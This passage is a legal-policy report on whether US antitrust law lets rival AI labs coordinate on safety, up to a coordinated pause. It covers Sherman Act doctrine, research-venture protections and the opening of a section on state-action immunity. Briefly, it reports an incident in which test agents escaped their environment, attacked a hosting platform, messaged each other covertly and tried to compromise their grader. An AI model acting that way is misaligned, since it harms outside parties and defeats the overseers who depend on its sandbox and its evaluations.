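# Antitrust immunity for AI safety coordination under active state supervision

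## Why rival AI labs seek antitrust protection for safety work

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The "frontier labs" that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competitors. Some of their executives and some lawyers argue that the law may stop the labs from agreeing on measures to make their models safer. One proposed answer is antitrust immunity, meaning complete protection from antitrust claims, whoever brings them. American law already grants immunity to private competitors in several industries, often on the condition that a public body supervises their conduct. A US state can provide that supervision under a doctrine dating from the Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), and some federal statutes give federal agencies a comparable role.

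### The race problem

A lab that holds back a model for three months of safety testing loses customers and its lead, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk of disaster. Economists call this a collective action problem because each lab might accept a slower pace if it could be sure the others would too. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this kind of commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety, and that voluntary coordination among labs could reduce the danger.

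An example with invented numbers shows why each lab needs assurance that its rival will slow down too. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. Each values a mutual slowdown at 10, racing while the other slows down at 8, and a mutual race at 4. A lab that slows down alone gets 0. If a lab believes its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If each lab puts *p* at 60 per cent, both will race, even though both prefer a mutual slowdown.

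An agreement that each side can check would raise *p*, but that might not be enough. If racing against a slower rival were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, and the labs would need a way to penalize breaches as well as detect them. Price-fixing cartels also depend on monitoring and penalties, which is partly why safety agreements make antitrust lawyers nervous.

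The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such races more formally. In the model, the outcome depends on the capability gap between two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Under some values both players want to pause but fear exploitation, as in the first version of the example above. Under others both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The column applies the model to the United States and China, but the same distinction matters between companies, because an assurance about rivals helps only those labs that would prefer to slow down together.

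It is debatable how strongly competition constrains the labs. OpenAI paused some of its training after a serious incident in July 2026, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay at Anthropic that November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes competitive pressure toward safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that job candidates often choose a company for its safety practices and that rivals then copy those practices. This is a company's account of its own influence, but the pause and the delay are examples of labs slowing down without a pact. Competition seems to make such restraint harder but not impossible, and presumably harder the longer the delay lasts.

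None of these decisions needed antitrust protection, because a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement with a competitor. The legal difficulty begins when a lab asks competitors for the assurance it would need to delay longer.

### Forms of coordination

Proposals for safety coordination range from exchanging information to deciding jointly what the labs will build. Incident reports are among the more modest proposals. For example, one lab might tell the others that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment, and explain which safeguard failed. Each recipient would then decide on its own what to change.

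A shared evaluation goes somewhat further. In the best-known example, from the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than it would have liked, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 compared well with Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. The exercise gave each lab an outside check on its models. It did not commit either lab to delay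 a release, so it is a precedent for joint testing but not for a pause.

Common standards affect the labs' commercial decisions more directly. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a capability checkpoint, under which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment certifications before further development or release. (Alignment means that a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) Such a rule may prevent a dangerous release, but it may also keep a competitor off the market because, as aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel*, a company that helps set the threshold influences when a rival's model clears it.

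Labs could also agree to limit the inputs to development. Holland & Knight list the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The last leads towards recursive self-improvement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's description of a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which Anthropic said nobody had yet built. Such limits are hard to verify from outside because, as The New Indian Express column observes, a data centre training an AI system's successor looks much like one answering users' questions.

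The most far-reaching form is a coordinated pause, in which rival labs agree to stop or slow specified training, internal use or release of models until stated conditions are met. The restraint is the purpose of the agreement. Under antitrust law, a deal between competitors to produce, develop or sell less than they would separately is an output restriction. Courts treat some output restrictions as illegal per se, without inquiring into their effects or the reasons for them, and weigh others under a "rule of reason". Which test would apply to a pause matters a great deal to the labs, but safety may not count as a defence under either.

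### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main antitrust provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. An informal, unwritten understanding can count as an agreement even if it is public, and a court may infer one from what the companies say and do.

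Four kinds of plaintiff can act against it:

- The Justice Department can seek a court order to end an agreement, and it can prosecute. A company convicted under Section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more under an alternative formula based on gain or loss, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. In practice the department keeps criminal cases for blatant conduct such as price fixing.
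- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reaches the same conduct through its own statute, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. Its usual remedy is an order to stop.
- State attorneys general can seek injunctions under federal law and damages on behalf of their residents. Most also have a state antitrust statute of their own to enforce.
- Private plaintiffs, such as customers and competitors, can seek an injunction, damages and their lawyers' fees.

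Private suits are so threatening because of the damages. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a court triples a successful plaintiff's proven loss. If subscribers prove that an unlawful agreement between four labs cost them $100 million, the judgment is $300 million, before fees. Each lab is liable for the whole amount and cannot make the others contribute. If one lab settles for $20 million, the court subtracts that sum after tripling the loss, and the plaintiffs can collect the remaining $280 million from any one of the other three.

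Loss would be hard to prove in an AI case, because plaintiffs would have to show what a better model that nobody sold would have been worth to them. But a lab has to defend itself long before a court reaches that question, and an injunction could end the coordination even if nobody recovers money.

### Who is bound by a promise of protection

Governments can reduce these risks in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to respect the protection. Immunity is a result, meaning that an antitrust claim fails, and a statutory exemption is one way to achieve it. A safe harbor protects conduct that meets certain conditions from some or all penalties, and its force depends on whether Congress or an agency created it.

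| Instrument | Who creates it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust immunity | Congress, or the courts through a doctrine such as state-action immunity | Every enforcer and private plaintiff with a claim inside the scope of the rule |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Every federal antitrust claimant, as far as the text reaches; state antitrust claims only if Congress displaces them |
| Statutory safe harbor | Congress | The same claimants, though it may remove only part of the penalty |
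| Agency safe harbor | The Justice Department or the FTC | The agency that issued it |
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department or the FTC | No court and no private plaintiff; the agency can revise or withdraw it |
| Enforcement discretion | The official who decides whether to sue | Nobody, including that official's successor |

Agency promises can be useful, since a company that knows how the Justice Department reads the law can plan accordingly, but agencies can withdraw them. According to aicentral, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, leaving companies without the "safety zones" in those guidelines. Nor can an agency waive a customer's right to sue. Customers generally have four years to bring a private damages claim, long enough for both the market and the administration to change.

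### The events of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called it arguably the company's most important development that month. The report raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and Felstead replied within the month that antitrust law might prevent one.

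The July incident made the idea urgent. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, when about 1,200 agents escaped their isolated environment. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

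Amodei answered on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing the rate at which models improve. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is that the July agents could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and had disregarded their instructions in the same way. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, though this is his forecast, not a finding of the investigations. He also argues that a slowdown would accomplish more now than in 2023, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

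The essay proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks; Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and in the November sequel he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. For antitrust purposes, however, an agreement to develop more slowly can restrict output just as an agreement to stop can.

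The second step raises the legal problem. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Holland & Knight quote a footnote that specifies "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Readers have understood this request differently. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for joint safety measures, and reports resistance from lawmakers who fear that it would strengthen the largest companies. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes a much broader waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The word "waiver" also leaves unclear which legal instrument Amodei wants. If it means a Justice Department decision not to sue, private plaintiffs could still do so.

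Dario Amodei says the most effective method is to regulate all American frontier labs, since regulation reaches those unwilling to cooperate. His statement appears in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still argues for voluntary standards because legislation takes time and AI is moving quickly.

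OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call for pacing but said two days after the essay that the company would not wait for an exemption or a law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays Bloomberg's report that Lehane saw no need for a waiver, and that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broad agreement to slow development. If so, Lehane and Amodei may not disagree about the law, because incident reports and joint tests carry less antitrust risk than limits on pace. The labs were also working on an industry standards body, according to a report in The Information that Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety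 and risks* summarises. Altman reportedly told employees that such a body could not rely on the US government to lead it. President Trump was dismissing the safety concerns as a hoax, so early government mediation looked unlikely.

Within the week, on 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action in a federal court in California, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which potentially harmed paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs seek treble damages and an injunction.

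The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, not leaked documents, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. These are allegations, and several executives endorsing the same idea is not the same as their companies making a binding commitment. Still, the suit shows that the labs are in an awkward position. Asking the government for protection gave the plaintiffs material, and no decision by a federal agency could have stopped them from filing.

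By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation, which existing law can accommodate, or as conduct that requires special protection. Existing law may well be enough for incident reports and shared evaluations. Limits on pace and coordinated pauses give private plaintiffs the most to attack, so a lab would want protection that binds everyone who can sue. A government that grants such protection gives up a check on some of the most powerful companies in the economy.

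## What antitrust law already allows and forbids

The value of immunity depends on what the labs want to do. A lab needs no protection to delay its own model, and very little to warn a rival about a security flaw. An agreement between rivals to hold back their models is riskier. A court may find it illegal without considering the labs' reasons, and a 1978 decision about engineers' fees, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, suggests that those reasons would not help much even if the court did consider them.

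### Agreements and independent decisions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Suppose Anthropic stops training a model that failed a safety test, and OpenAI reads the announcement and decides to re-examine a similar model. Customers end up with fewer models, but the companies haven't agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than telephone companies behaving alike, because plaintiffs have to allege facts that suggest an agreement.

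Companies can reach an agreement without signing a contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The Court upheld the trial judge's inference that the distributors had agreed with one another, since each knew that the others had the same proposal and that the plan required all of them to take part.

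The FTC can challenge an offer to collude even if nobody accepts it, because its own statute does not require an agreement. In 2006 it settled a complaint against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how a price war with the company's only rival could end. In a similarly conditional statement from June 2026, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". The statement concerns safety, not prices, and a conditional statement is not an agreement, but a lawyer would want to know how the other developers replied.

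In an older example, OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. The charter also mentions "case-by-case agreements". The promise could therefore become an agreement to restrict output if OpenAI carried it out.

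### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat price fixing, market division and most output restrictions between competitors as illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants may not argue that it was reasonable, though a private plaintiff must also prove that the agreement injured them. Courts justify this strict rule by their experience with such agreements. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court said that judges ordinarily condemn output limits "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

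The defendant in that case, the association that runs American college sports, had limited the number of football games that colleges could televise. Yet the Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. The Court still struck down the limit.

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market, for example by raising prices or reducing quality. The defendants may then show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If the plaintiff can't show this, the court weighs the benefit against the harm. Where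 the harm is obvious, courts sometimes shorten the inquiry. Plaintiffs often fail at the first step because the defendants are too small to affect the market, but the leading AI labs could hardly rely on that.

Restrictions can also escape per se condemnation if they are ancillary, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers had built a store together and promised not to sell each other's main products there. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the retailers might not have joined the project without that promise. According to Clubic, a French technology site, the restriction must be secondary and proportionate, and the argument becomes much weaker if a pause is the main part of the agreement.

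The doctrine could cover a promise to keep a model unreleased for two weeks while a joint team tests it. It would be much harder to apply to a six-month halt in all training that merely accompanies a joint research programme. Holland & Knight advise that an agreement to slow development collectively looks very different to a court from one to fund safety research jointly while each lab sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, similarly argues in Clubic that the labs put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown when they could have emphasised common safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. Better wording helps only if it describes the agreement accurately, however, and the labs' internal messages could show that delay was the aim.

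### Safety as a defence after *Professional Engineers*

The leading case on safety justifications is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade competitive bidding, so members could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition benefits buyers, in safety as well as price, and that judges could not reopen that decision for one industry. The Court also refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety, because cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can be dangerous too, and exempting them all would leave little of the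 statute.

The case for a coordinated pause has the same structure. The labs would say that competition drives them to cut corners, with potentially disastrous results, and that they must therefore compete less. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on third parties. This weakens the Court's economic reasoning, since a client choosing an engineer can take safety into account, while a chatbot subscriber has little reason to weigh a risk to everyone else. Still, a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court knew that. A trial judge would probably consider the difference one of degree and follow the precedent.

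The labs would do better to argue that a pause benefits competition. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them.

A pause can raise a market's expected output. Suppose the market would produce one unit a year for 20 years, a six-month pause would reduce output by half a unit, and a catastrophe would end the market at the start. The pause then raises expected output if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than roughly 2.5 percentage points. The labs would find it extremely difficult to prove such a reduction in court, because there is no record of similar catastrophes from which to estimate it. Many cartels could also claim to be protecting their industry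 from its own conduct. And if a judge applied the per se rule, the labs could not present the calculation at all. Lawrence's argument therefore needs a joint project to which the pause is secondary, and it is not obvious what that project would be.

*Professional Engineers* is more permissive toward rules that help buyers choose. The Court accepted that ethical norms can "regulate and promote" competition and may then fall under the rule of reason. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it required a fuller inquiry into a dental association's limits on advertising, because patients struggle to compare dentists and the limits might have prevented misleading claims. By analogy, labs could defend a common test whose published results let customers compare models. A promise to withhold the models from those customers is harder to defend on this ground.

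### Threat reports

Sharing threat reports is the easiest of the proposed arrangements to defend. For example, a lab might send its rivals the text of an attack that defeats its safeguards. Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason unless the exchange is part of a price-fixing or similar agreement, and a technical warning contains little information about prices.

The Justice Department and the FTC took this view of cybersecurity in a joint policy statement in April 2014. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes their conclusion that sharing cyber threat information was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition". The agencies explained that such information is usually very technical and quite unlike current or future prices, output or business plans. The National Law Review quotes their warning to companies not to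 use an exchange "as a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition".

AI incident reports fit this reasoning well if they stay technical. A report that a safeguard failed is similar to the warnings the agencies had in mind. But if the report adds that the lab will delay its next model until March, competitors can use that to plan their own releases. Felstead names projected release dates and pricing plans as material that could soften competition even without an agreement. The labs can reduce this risk by leaving out commercial details and sending reports through security staff who have no say over releases. The agencies' statement covers only cybersecurity, and as guidance it does not bind private plaintiffs.

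What labs do with a shared report can matter more under antitrust law than the sharing itself. Several American labs accuse Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model and so copies some of its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony on this from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said antitrust law had made members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Caution about countering it is easier to understand, because if one lab describes a suspicious account, each recipient can make its own decision, but if they all agree to cut off the customer, that is a joint refusal to deal, which courts sometimes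 treat as illegal per se.

### Shared evaluations and the research act

Sharing evaluations of unreleased models can reveal to competitors what each model does well, how expensive it is to run and when it may be ready. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been a reason. Trade secrets and mutual distrust would also explain the choice. To limit what competitors learn, labs testing unreleased models together would need rules on who sees the results. An outside evaluator could report dangerous behaviour to all participants and everything else only to the model's developer.

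Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research with a 1984 statute, which it extended to joint production in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act covers experiments, the "testing of models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes", and the exchange and analysis of research information. Courts must apply the rule of reason to anyone "making or performing a contract" to carry out such a venture, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The relevant market may include worldwide capacity where appropriate, which could help American labs argue that Chinese models still compete with theirs.

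The act also offers protection from treble damages. To qualify, the parties must notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the participants and the venture's nature and objectives within 90 days of signing a written agreement. One of the agencies then publishes a notice. From publication, or after 30 days if no notice appears, a plaintiff who sues over conduct within the notification can recover only actual damages, with interest and legal costs. The agencies do not approve the venture, and they can still sue to stop it.

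Labs that test each other's models under a contract could probably use these provisions now. Just Security objects that formal contracts are a poor fit for fast-moving research and that researchers who spot a danger need to call their counterparts immediately. This objection is fair when companies that have never worked together would have to rely on the act in an emergency. It is less convincing for labs that cooperate regularly, because they could sign a standing agreement and file notice of it before they need it.

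The act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of the parties' products, with narrow exceptions. The two-week delay during testing would therefore probably fall outside the definition. That would not by itself make the delay unlawful, but the labs would have to defend it as an ancillary restraint without the act's protection.

### A common release standard

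Whether a common release standard is lawful depends largely on what the labs promise to do with it. If an independent body publishes a test for dangerous capabilities and each lab decides for itself whether to apply it, the legal risk is modest. Courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason because common standards can improve products and help buyers compare them. But if the labs promise one another not to release a model until it passes, they have agreed to restrict output whenever a model fails.

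Standards can also keep rivals out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust judgment stand. An AI standard written mainly by the largest labs would likewise be suspected of excluding rivals, particularly if smaller developers could not afford the required tests.

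A safety standard can also raise antitrust problems if it keeps companies from exceeding it. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns in Clubic that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as an agreement not to improve products. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for cooperating on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. Similarly, in 1969 the Justice Department charged American carmakers with conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI labs would be wise to leave every participant free to adopt stricter safeguards, and to adopt them earlier.

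The research act protects standards bodies more than their members. A qualifying organisation must be open and balanced, and must decide by consensus with due process and a right of appeal. Courts then judge it under the rule of reason, and after notification it is protected from treble damages. The act excludes participating companies from its definition of the organisation, and it preserves ordinary liability for participants likely to benefit directly from a standard. A lab that helped write an unlawful standard could therefore owe treble damages even if the standards body did not.

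### The coordinated pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead considers the most developed proposal of its kind. It starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training that model, stops developing and deploying similar ones, and withholds related research. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes only after the danger has been investigated, safeguards are in place and agreed safety thresholds have been met.

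Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to organise this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. The voluntary version relies on public pressure, and no lab makes a commitment. Felstead sees little risk here because there is no agreement. The practical difficulty is that labs may ignore the pressure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all labs to pause for six months, and none did.

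In the contractual version, the labs agree to commission outside tests, notify each other of failures and pause together. Felstead sees considerable risk, since a court could well treat the contract as a plain output restriction and condemn it per se. The labs could reply that judges have no experience with such agreements, which has sometimes persuaded the Supreme Court to apply the rule of reason. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court held that having little antitrust experience with the health care industry did not justify relaxing the per se rule against price fixing.

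In Alaga and Schuett's third version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs a respectable argument for being judged under the rule of reason. He still sees a coordinated restraint, because one company's failure stops another company's work.

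AI labs that each signed a separate contract with a common auditor could still be found to have agreed with each other. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded toy makers, one by one, to restrict sales to discount clubs. A federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had agreed with each other, partly because they had wanted assurance that their competitors would do the same. AI labs want a common auditor to get much the same assurance. A lab could reduce the risk by promising, whether or not others do, to pause only when its own model fails the audit. Such a contract looks like an ordinary outside inspection, but it would not stop rivals with similar models from continuing.

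Alaga and Schuett also consider a pause required by law. Felstead sees no antitrust violation in that case, since companies that obey a binding rule are not conspiring with each other.

The contractual version has a deeper problem because, as Felstead observes, the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also establish the existence and terms of an agreement.

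| Feature | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm commitment | Labs will not give up their lead on the strength of a hope | It is the agreement |
| Defined triggers and end conditions | Everyone must know when to stop and restart | They state what the labs restricted and for how long |
| Notice of failed tests | Competitors must know when the duty to pause begins | It shows rivals exchanging information about future products |
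| Verification | Secret training would be profitable | It resembles the monitoring in a price-fixing cartel |
| Penalties | A lab might accept detection as a cost | They show that the promise was binding |

Removing these features would weaken the evidence of an agreement, but it would also weaken the pause. The labs could still lose in court, because an informal understanding can also count as an agreement. Their purpose would differ from a cartel's, but purpose is not a defence under the per se rule.

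The research act does not solve the problem either. Felstead concludes that its exclusion of output restrictions probably rules out pauses, and the text supports him on pauses in both development and release. The act excludes restrictions on marketing and on production outside the venture. It also excludes agreements that limit a party's other research and development, unless the parties reasonably need them to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information or results. Congress would have to amend the act for it to cover a pause.

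### Joint lobbying

Competitors have a broad right to petition the government together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, a joint attempt to persuade officials does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies hope to harm competitors. The labs can therefore meet to draft a bill, lobby Congress for immunity or ask a regulator to impose a pause on everyone. Their lobbying is still protected if the government then imposes the pause.

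Protection ends when companies restrain trade themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation, and many people thought their cause was just, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se. Labs that jointly stopped releasing models until Congress regulated AI would be in a similar position. The doctrine also excludes sham petitions, which companies use only to burden a competitor with the process. Nor does it automatically protect lobbying of a private standards body, as the Court held in *Allied Tube*, a case against steel conduit makers.

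A protected request can still be used as evidence against whoever made it. In *Pennington* itself, the Supreme Court said that a trial judge may admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct, if it is relevant and not unduly prejudicial. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* rely on Amodei's request for a waiver in this way. They cannot recover damages for the request, but they can try to use it to explain a slowdown that they say followed.

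### Whether the labs need an exemption

Officials and lawyers who say existing law is sufficient do not all mean the same thing. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division until late 2024, says "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. He distinguishes threat sharing from an exemption that might shelter cartel-like conduct. Mondaq also reports that Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, considers the existing framework adequate, alluded to the 2014 statement, and has offered to meet any lab with a concrete concern. Neither has said a binding pause would be lawful.

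Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argues in a post quoted by Mondaq that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". If regulators can act against an unsafe model directly, its makers have less reason to coordinate, but whether coordination is legal is a separate question. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was speaking about talks that seemed to concern safety cooperation, not a broad slowdown. Of those who say current law is enough, only Lawrence clearly extends the claim to agreements that might hold back development.

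Felstead disagrees with Kanter less than the public argument suggests. He thinks joint testing and incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge, but worries that companies will avoid them anyway because defending a lawful project is expensive. According to Clubic, an investigation might take several years and involve millions of pages of documents and the preservation of devices belonging to hundreds of employees. Felstead worries that the pause agreement, however, may actually be illegal. An exemption would therefore reassure companies about joint testing, but it would make many pauses legal that otherwise would not be.

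The evidence that uncertainty deters safety work is suggestive but comes mainly from interested parties. Besides Meserole's testimony, it includes a Just Security article that relies on off-the-record comments by lab employees, who say company lawyers often block cooperation because of antitrust risk. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill to protect such cooperation. Cybersecurity offers some independent support, since the agencies acknowledged in 2014 that lawyers' advice was making companies hesitate to share information about threats. However, fear of antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer without any exemption. This fear may have kept cooperation shallow, but the labs' reluctance to show competitors their best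 work may also have done so.

Critics mostly object to a broader request. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller emphasises how much safety work the labs can already do without a waiver. His view is compatible with Ferguson's suspicion, because companies can be largely free to share test results and still have no right to agree on the pace of development.

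In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers about a joint slowdown from its panel of antitrust experts. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that existing principles suffice but agency guidance would help. One contributor preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers lack the incentive to avoid risks to society. Another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The panel is small, and the Chamber selects its members and publishes their answers anonymously, so the results don't measure opinion across the profession.

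One contributor who favoured guidance argued that agencies could not weigh lost competition against safety, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that comparison and the agencies lack the authority and expertise to make it. If this is right, agencies could use new guidance to reassure labs that exchange threat reports or test each other's models, but not to approve a pause on safety grounds.

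## State-action immunity and the need for a clear state policy

Federal agencies may lack the authority to approve a pause on safety grounds, but a state legislature can decide to replace competition in a field with regulation. Under the state-action doctrine, federal antitrust law then does not apply. Private companies can share this immunity on two conditions. The first is that the state has a clear policy of displacing competition in that field. A general AI safety statute would probably not contain such a policy.

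### The raisin case

State-action immunity comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Parker, Director of Agriculture, et al. v. Brown* (1943), a dispute over California's raisin crop. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) explains that raisin prices soared during the First World War and crashed afterwards, while farmers planted more grapes. In 1933 California passed a statute that restricted how much of a crop could reach the market.

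Under the programme for 1940, growers could sell only 30 per cent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels. Half of the crop went into a pool that a committee sold off to keep the market stable. At least another fifth went into a surplus pool, mostly for by-products. The price to growers rose from $45 a ton before the programme to $55 or more immediately afterwards. Porter Brown, a raisin grower and packer who had already promised some of the 1940 crop to buyers, sued to stop officials from enforcing the programme against him.

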